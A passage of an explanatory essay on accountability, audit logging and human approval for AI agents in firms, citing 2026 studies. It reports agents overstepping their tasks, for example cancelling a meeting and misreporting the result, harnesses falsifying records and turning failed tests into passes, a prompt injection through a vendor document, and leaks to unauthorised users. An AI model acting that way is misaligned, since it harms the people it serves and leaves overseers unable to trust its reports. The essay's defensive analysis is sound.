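Rank is easy to write down but difficult for models to apply when there are many levels. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best of ten models on a benchmark called ManyIH-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 42.7% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, although it scored above 99% on tests with only two levels. Newer models have since replaced both.

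Yang and colleagues rank the simulated users in their benchmark, but they say the ranking is a feature of the test and not a recommendation. They prefer authority that comes from explicit policy, such as ownership, delegation or consent. In one experiment they told four models that authority followed task ownership, then gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title. Three models did about as well as when titles and authority matched, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. Task ownership therefore seems to be a workable rule, but the firm has to decide in advance who owns an email that concerns both a complaint and a sale.

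When nobody has settled ownership, agents should stop and ask, but they do not reliably do so. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using. In one run, an agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free up the room and reported only that it had made the booking. Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and broke the existing one in 44.5% of runs. Even when agents reported the conflict, they interfered before the user had decided in 65.6% of cases and left the decision to the user in 19.4%. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by about seven percentage points, to 49.9% of runs.

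These agents could act without approval, and they faced competing tasks rather than two managers, so the rates may not apply to an office. The result is still a strong reason to use software to enforce a pause. If the support manager's hold had changed the agent's permissions, the mail server would have refused the email no matter how the agent interpreted its instructions.

Joint consent suits actions that are hard to undo and affect both people. But coordinating several people is difficult for agents. When Yang and colleagues had agents schedule meetings, success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher if one organiser spoke for everyone than if the agent had to deal with each participant. Requiring joint consent for a firm's routine emails would cause delays and failed tasks.

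Giving each operator a separate agent would not remove the problem. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, all four models served authorised users better one-on-one, but three of them also leaked more to an unauthorised user who was alone with the agent. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of those conversations and in none when legitimate users were present. Separate agents could also have sent the Harlow email, since the sales manager's agent might never have seen the hold.

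### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Several people contributed to the Harlow email. The sales manager asked for it, the support manager put the hold in a chat message, an engineer built an agent that passed on only the latest instruction, and someone let two departments share that agent without a rule for conflicts. Each can truthfully say that the others' decisions mattered too.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Bovens took the phrase from him. Thompson held individuals responsible if they contributed to the outcome and could not plead ignorance or compulsion, rather than blaming whoever was at the top or the group as a whole. Ignorance was no excuse if it came from negligence. By this test, the sales manager has a good defence unless she could easily have looked up the hold. The engineer has a weaker one, because conflicting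 requests are a foreseeable result of sharing an agent.

Harlow does not need this analysis to get a remedy. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. The firm is responsible to outsiders for what its agents do, but it still has to find out who did what to correct the cause and treat its staff fairly.

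The opposite danger is that one person takes all the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest human can protect the system by absorbing the blame, even after having little control over it. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they were poorly prepared to handle. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

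Delegation tokens could make this worse. In the Harlow case, the sales manager's name appears at every hop and the engineer's at none, because engineers do not sign grants for individual tasks. A tamper-proof chain would lead an investigator quickly and confidently to the person who knew least about the cause. Shi and DiFranzo describe a similar shift, in which detailed records leave users to check an agent's work when it is too late to prevent the harm. The record should link each run to the people who configured and approved the agent.

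### One named owner for each agent

A common reply is that every agent should have one named owner. This solves part of the many-hands problem, because a manager or regulator knows whom to question first. The article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends such an owner, but it also suggests dividing the work of control among an access-management team, a risk owner, a platform team and security operations. The named owner might then have to answer for permissions that another team set and logs that a third team kept.

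Naming an owner also does not make an agent obey that person. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their agents an owner, then had 20 researchers try to make the agents misbehave over two weeks. Some agents ran file commands for almost anyone who asked, and the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. Their instructions named the owner, but they had no reliable way to verify who was speaking. Two agents rejected an email from someone posing as their owner, but then checked the claim by messaging the owner's chat account, which the email had said was stolen.

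An owner cannot vouch for every action, because even a few agents can produce more records than one person can read. A policy of holding the owner responsible for each action would create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

A named owner is still useful if that person is responsible only for what they can control. The owner can reasonably answer for who may instruct the agent, what it may do, which rule settles conflicts and how quickly someone responds to a warning. The owner needs the authority and time to narrow the agent's permissions or stop it. If the customer agent's owner had asked for a conflict rule and a director had refused to pay for it, the record should include that refusal, and the director should answer for it.

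Records of who owns an agent also need dates, because people change jobs. If an agent keeps running under a former employee's name, no one is accountable for it. When an owner leaves, software can suspend the agent until someone else accepts the role.

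## Making records complete and hard to alter

After an incident, the people named in a record may have a motive to change it. An engineer whose configuration caused a leak might delete a warning, or a manager might backdate an approval. An investigator needs to know whether anyone changed the record later, whether it was accurate when the software wrote it, and whether anything is missing. Cryptography is good at detecting later changes. Checking accuracy and completeness depends on where the software records events and whether another system recorded the same events independently.

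### Detecting later changes

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3, and each level leaves a weakness.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can edit entries without leaving a trace |
| 1: append-only | The storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones | If the storage fails to enforce this, nothing in the entries reveals a change |
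| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a code computed from the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every code |
| 3: signed | Software signs entries, or batches of them, with a secret key | Whoever holds the key can sign a false version |

The code in a level 2 log is a *hash*. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any amount of data into 32 bytes, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different result. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, computes the hash of each record like this:

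hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "joined to".

Three records from the email case make a short chain. The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after an edit to record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy check blocks the first draft | a41c | 3f82 |
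| 2 | A manager approves the second draft | 7be0 | d116 |
| 3 | The agent sends the second draft | c95d | 08fa |

If someone edits record 1 so that the check appears to have allowed the first draft, the hash of record 1 becomes 3f82. Record 2 still contains the old hash, a41c, so the link breaks. Putting 3f82 into record 2 changes record 2's hash to d116, which breaks the link to record 3. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute every later hash. Even then, an auditor who kept a copy of the original final hash, c95d, would see that the new final hash doesn't match it.

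Without that copy, the auditor would notice nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. Someone with administrative control could rewrite the chain from any point. They could also remove records from the end, and the remaining records would still form a valid chain. BioFirewall's checking software can therefore compare the log with a final hash and entry count kept elsewhere.

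A *digital signature* adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The logging software signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. If the agent's own software holds the private key, the signature proves only that this software produced the entry, so a separate logging service should hold the key. Nian and colleagues point out that someone may have edited an old log before the firm signed it, and signing it later does not fix that.

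A *Merkle tree* lets a firm prove with little data that a single record belongs to a large log. Suppose a customer's lawyer wants proof that an approval was in Tuesday's log of five million records. With only a hash chain, the firm might have to supply a hash for every later record, up to 160 megabytes. To build a Merkle tree, software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. The firm gives the lawyer the neighbouring hash at each level, and the lawyer recomputes the root. Five million records need 23 levels, so the proof contains about 23 hashes, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof can show that today's log only adds to yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already protects billions of certificates this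 way.

The lawyer still has to trust the root, which a dishonest firm could replace along with the log. An *outside witness* prevents this by keeping a dated copy of the root beyond the firm's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log. These techniques are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamping documents.

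Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside witness. Their software groups events into batches and links the batches:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t. The witness receives only Rₜ, a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about the events, with a link to the previous value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer matches. On simulated workloads, the full system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder events, or to show different histories to different people, and raised no false alarms. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For a firm with five million records a day, that is four minutes of computing time and 2.6 gigabytes of storage daily.

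Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness, at $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $115 a day for the same firm. They consider this worthwhile mainly when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. A timestamping service may be cheaper for a firm with a regular auditor. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right unless the people who run the storage are under investigation. The firm then needs someone outside their control to hold a copy of the root.

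The firm also has to decide how often to send the witness a new root. Someone who takes over the logging computer can rewrite any records made since the last root was sent. With hourly roots and five million records a day, an intruder could rewrite about 208,000 records. The intruder can also write false entries from then on, and no hash or signature will reveal that they are false.

### Whether a record was true when written

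In most agent systems, the record comes from the *harness*, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness protected its records with a hash chain, which still passed verification in all 28 runs.

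Records can also mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, or one with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 runs in one set of 28, and each record looked complete. In the email case, a similar gap would hide the blocked first draft. Such gaps were uncommon across the study. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 they had not altered, nearly all from SWE-agent.

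Careful reading is a poor way to find these problems. The researchers made one small, deliberately inconspicuous change to each of 115 records and asked people and models whether anyone had altered them. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The model best at telling them apart, Claude Sonnet 5, identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

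A second log, which the harness could not write to, worked much better, exposing all 28 falsified records. It stored the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared the two logs to find events missing from the harness's record and entries that the harness had invented or changed.

In a stricter test with a different company's model, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing anything false. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Further exemptions reduced the 37 to one. A firm should therefore expect to adjust the rules for each record format before relying on the results.

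Where the second log is made also matters. In another experiment, a harness changed failed test results into passes before showing them to the model, so the message log contained the same false results as the harness's record. But the program log had stored the failed tests' exit codes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A record made close to an action's effect is harder to falsify than an agent's description of the action, and for a payment the closest record is usually the bank's.

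These experiments covered five harnesses on coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The comparison also assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. The model provider's records can serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second log exactly. Firms would have to add such a log themselves, because none of the 16 agent frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

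### Finding what is missing

If records have consecutive numbers, a gap reveals a deletion, but an action that the software never recorded leaves no gap. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no analysis of an agent's own log can make up for such an omission. For example, an agent's log might show two emails, both sent with a person's approval. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and the log had omitted it, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot confirm that a person approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the log passes verification in either case.

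Showing that a firm broke a rule is easier than showing that it always followed it. If the rule is that every email an agent sends needs approval, one unapproved email proves a violation, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm that every email was approved, an auditor also needs a full list of emails from a source the agent does not control.

Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Before looking at any records, the auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March. The auditor also names three logs to compare: those from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

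| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the email before it left | The email complied |
| The agent's log contains a confirmation from a chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the rule |
| The firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway recorded four emails, but the agent's signed log contains three | Undecidable for the fourth |

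The chat confirmation does not meet the firm's rule, which requires an approval on the permission server that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent's software wrote the confirmation, so an auditor would have to trust that software. For the lost hour, the auditor can report only poor record-keeping.

The agent may have sent the fourth email through a route that its log did not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot tell which from the gateway's log because the account is shared. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could at least tell whether the agent was responsible. Zhao also recommends checking the agent's log against the gateway's, since an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have gone out.

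Zhao did not run an agent or test the method on real records. But the underlying practice is well established. Financial auditors compare a company's books with confirmations from outside parties. Mail servers, payment processors and databases can provide similar evidence about agents, and firms can require agents to take their most consequential actions through such systems. Other actions, such as summarising a document the agent has already opened, may leave no trace outside the agent's own record.

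Software can do the matching, leaving people to examine the mismatches. But if 0.1% of five million records failed to match, the firm would still have 5,000 cases a day, more than half of what its 50 reviewers can read. Many would probably be clerical errors, such as a missing identifier, so putting a shared identifier on every action and receipt would save reviewers a lot of time.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) limits the exercise to the system as it stood on 21 July.

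### Checking before an action and recovering lost records

A firm can place software between an agent and its tools to record actions at a point the agent does not control. Aegis, the checking software that Nian and colleagues timed, works this way. It extracts the text in each tool call, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. This puts Aegis at level 3 of the integrity scale.

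Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would be unlikely to notice this, since a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set, but the researchers had selected these attacks themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

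False alarms are a bigger practical problem than delay. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a firm making five million harmless calls a day would face 60,000 mistaken interruptions. A firm could record every call but block calls only for a few serious risks.

Sometimes no log is available, for example when someone has copied an agent's text into a report or a support ticket. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to tell agents apart by planting faint patterns in their text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who has the keys scores each stretch of text against every agent, and a lasting change in the best match marks the point where another agent took over.

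The method attributed most of the text to the right agent. It also recovered the order in which agents contributed, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. That order can differ from the order in which agents instructed one another, because several may have worked at the same time before one of them assembled the text.

The method did much worse on transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed, identifying the agent responsible for the failure in fewer than a quarter of cases. It might help show where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to establish which agent was responsible.

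The method also works only if each agent uses its key while writing, so a firm cannot apply it to old text or to a supplier's agents that never had keys. The same research group built and tested both this method and Aegis, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

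## Asking a person before an agent acts

Recording a leaked email doesn't undo the leak, so a firm can also make the agent wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. Many agent products already do this with approval prompts. In recent experiments, people refused from about one in 20 to three in four dangerous requests, depending partly on how often the software asked and what it showed them.

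### How often people refuse a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, an AI reviewer that judges an action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

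Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop could come from differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts. But it also fits the familiar pattern of *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive many requests stop looking closely at them.

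Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, which suggests that they are willing to disagree with the agent when they can easily judge its proposals.

Many people turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine,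 but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic's experiment has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real project. All the tasks involved coding. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A high block rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on other data.

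The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People generally choose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Two smaller experiments found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni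 and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people refused 45% of the requests that broke the instructions.

In both studies, bad requests were common and the participants had little to do except judge them. In an office, dangerous requests are rare and arrive while people are busy with something else. Anthropic's figure is therefore probably closer to what a firm should expect, although operators who would be held responsible for the damage might do better.

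### What the prompt displays

Hossain and colleagues tested a type of harm that a person can easily miss when asked to approve a single action. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks normal. The only problem is the source of the file's contents, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

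The researchers compared four displays, with 20 people using each.

| Display | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

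In the invoice example, the last display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The display links to the steps that support this statement, but the person decides whether the action breaks the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays contained identical facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance. Neither worked especially well when the violation depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. A firm would also need software to work out the consequence of each request. The researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some would never have appeared on the screen.

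The fuller display took about twice as long to read as the short one. In the hypothetical firm, one operator's agents take 2,500 actions a day. Approving all of them at 33 seconds each would take 23 hours, so a firm can use informative prompts only if it rarely asks for approval.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI system wears down the abilities a person needs to oversee it. Better displays would not solve this problem. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing. The operator then steps in only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill and awareness matter most.

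The paper connects this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. An operator who reads "Send the renewal offer?" already has the agent's answer and only decides whether to object.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, including whether people approve a model's output. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may teach a model to produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not observed it in a deployed agent.

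Most of the paper's evidence about skill comes from related activities, such as essay writing with a chatbot and colonoscopy with AI assistance. It also cites developers who said they had become distant from the code they had to review. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, some developers likewise felt less familiar with their code once a dashboard did the tracking they used to do themselves. None of this evidence measures how much worse a person gets at catching an agent's mistakes after a year of overseeing it. Anthropic's August experiment measured a decline within one session, and a break that might restore attention would not restore a skill lost over months.

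Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds:

- adding friction at important moments, for example by having people write down their own decision before they see the agent's;
- asking for fewer decisions, by setting limits in advance, grouping related actions and letting software check whatever doesn't need judgement;
- measuring the quality of oversight, for example by checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much;
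- training people to evaluate AI output and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- scheduling breaks and rotating people between tasks;
- giving the job to people who know the subject and do not benefit from approval, and removing targets that reward speed.

The paper acknowledges that some of these remedies have drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder. Measuring how long employees take to approve things is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can just wait before clicking.

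*Canaries*, errors that a firm plants to see whether people catch them, seem especially useful. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method. If the hypothetical firm showed each of its 2,000 operators one fake dangerous request a week, it could measure its average catch rate to within about two percentage points. Approving a fake request would have no effect, and operators would have a reason to keep reading the requests.

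### Approving each step or being ready to step in

Anthropic is more optimistic about people who stop approving every action. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

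The company concludes that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. It argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The August results strongly support the second claim. If people refuse about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, a law requiring hundreds of prompts a day would mostly produce records of people clicking "approve". Those records could create a moral crumple zone, because they would show that an operator authorised an action that almost nobody in the same position would have stopped.

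The usage data support the first claim less well. They count interruptions without measuring how many prevented harm. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The interruption data come from a single coding product, and people can often test code before they release it, whereas lawyers or doctors may have to redo much of the agent's work to check it.

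A person also needs time to step in. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which might be enough to stop a misguided edit. But an agent can send an email almost instantly, and an operator watching five agents may be looking at the wrong one. Watching an agent closely enough to catch such mistakes removes much of the benefit of using it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant said that this turned a user of AI into something more like its maintainer.

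Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that routine approvals should be reduced, but they object that a stop button alone does not keep people ready to intervene. A firm should consider an operator ready only if they know what each agent is doing, have time to react and have recently practised the work. If an action happens too fast for an operator to react, the firm needs a check before it happens.

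### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, called the *fan-out*:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work acceptably without help, and attention time is how long a person then needs to put it back on course. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can oversee. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6, because while the first agent works alone, the person has time to give four minutes to each of five others.

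This is an upper limit, because an operator with six such agents would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes up four minutes in every 24, so four agents would keep the operator busy for 67% of the time and five for 83%.

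Agents also have to wait. Two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of four minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3.5. In simulations of one person supervising several drones, including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones the person could handle by up to 67%. The biggest cause was people failing to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, capacity fell by 36%.

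People also have to guess how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person believes it can. The paper found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and argues that actual capacity falls further below the limit as the gap between belief and reality grows. An operator who checks a reliable agent every five minutes instead of every 20 would have a fan-out of only 2.25. If an operator leaves an unreliable agent alone for an hour, it may have been going wrong for 40 minutes by the time they check.

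Many people already work near these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) studied a group of OpenAI employees and found that 28.6% had managed five or more agents at once at some point. Fan-out does not measure how well they supervised those agents. If the operator in the example spent two minutes on each agent instead of four, the formula would give 11 agents, even if the operator saved the time by no longer reading. A firm that uses fan-out to set workloads should measure attention time while people are reviewing carefully, and use canaries to check that they still catch mistakes.

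### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple rule for a firm is to ask a person only if

chance of harm × loss × reviewer's catch rate > cost of asking

The chance of harm is the probability that this action is harmful, and the catch rate is the probability that the person would refuse a harmful action. The rule is a basic form of expected-utility reasoning, which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied to decisions about when software should offer help.

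Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $10. Asking a perfect reviewer before the agent acts would be worth $10, but asking a real one is worth less because they catch only some of the harm.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.50 |
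| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | $5.96 |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, short description | 45.0% | $4.50 |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, consequence displayed | 75.8% | $7.58 |

If an operator's time costs $60 an hour, a 16-second decision costs 27 cents and a 33-second decision costs 55 cents. The prompt in this example is usually worth showing. But most of an agent's actions are more like one with a one in a million chance of the same loss, for which a prompt would be worth less than eight cents even at the highest catch rate.

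Asking also delays the work, interrupts the operator and leads people to refuse some legitimate actions by mistake. Each prompt also reduces the attention people give to later ones, and this effect is the hardest to notice. Suppose that, in the example, 50 routine prompts come before the risky action and reduce the operator's chance of catching it from 17% to 5%. The prompt for that action is then worth $0.50 instead of $1.70, and the operator has already spent nearly $14 worth of time on the routine prompts.

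*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person reviewing agent actions, using 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, called the capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

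This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. The simulated reviewer is also far too good at the start, given that Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early on. Still, the simulation shows how asking more often can let more harm through. Asking more often can also help an attacker. In the same simulation, when reviewers were asked about 88% of routine actions, a malicious request got through 40% of the time after an attacker had added 50 harmless ones. When they were asked about 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

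Asking a person adds less protection when an automatic check may already have caught the harm. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only 6 of those. Adding a person to auto mode would have stopped an extra 0.6% of the 1,053 commands, so in the $100,000 example the prompt would be worth about six cents. If the possible loss were $10 million, it would be worth $5.70. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison supports using human approval mainly for very large losses when a good automatic check is in place. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

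The rule depends on estimates that a firm may get badly wrong. The firm rarely knows how likely a new kind of action is to cause harm. It may also leave out losses that fall on someone else, such as a customer whose data the agent disclosed. The firm should count these losses in full, since otherwise it will ask too rarely about the actions most likely to hurt outsiders.

### Choosing which actions wait for a person

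Letting people decide in advance can reduce prompts. Yan had a group of 35 set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 such actions that went through in the group with standing rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Yan recruited some participants for this group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Even so, a firm should not assume operators will write useful limits for themselves.

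*Approving plans.* Reviewing a plan gives people fewer and more meaningful decisions, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect preferences about how to do the work, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how often users catch problems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers draft plans with agents to agree on requirements and make later oversight easier. But Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same study, warn that developers may assume the plan accurately describes what the agent will do. In the invoice example, the original plan could have been acceptable, because the malicious note appeared only after the agent had started.

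Further checks during the task can help. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time people spend confirming steps, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, this reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it. The model counts an error only as lost time, so it would need a separate term for harm before a firm could use it to decide when an agent may contact a customer.

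*Approving only irreversible actions* concentrates attention on mistakes that nobody can fix later. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, each operator in the hypothetical firm would get 20 prompts a day, which would take only 11 minutes even at 33 seconds each. Software development made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and the irreversible share would be much higher for agents that mainly send email.

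Software also has to identify which actions are irreversible. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by consequence, using their names and descriptions. When a simulated user had banned a category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%. A harmful result can also come from several steps that each look reversible. For example, an agent could copy confidential data into a shared folder, and others could read it before anyone deleted the copy.

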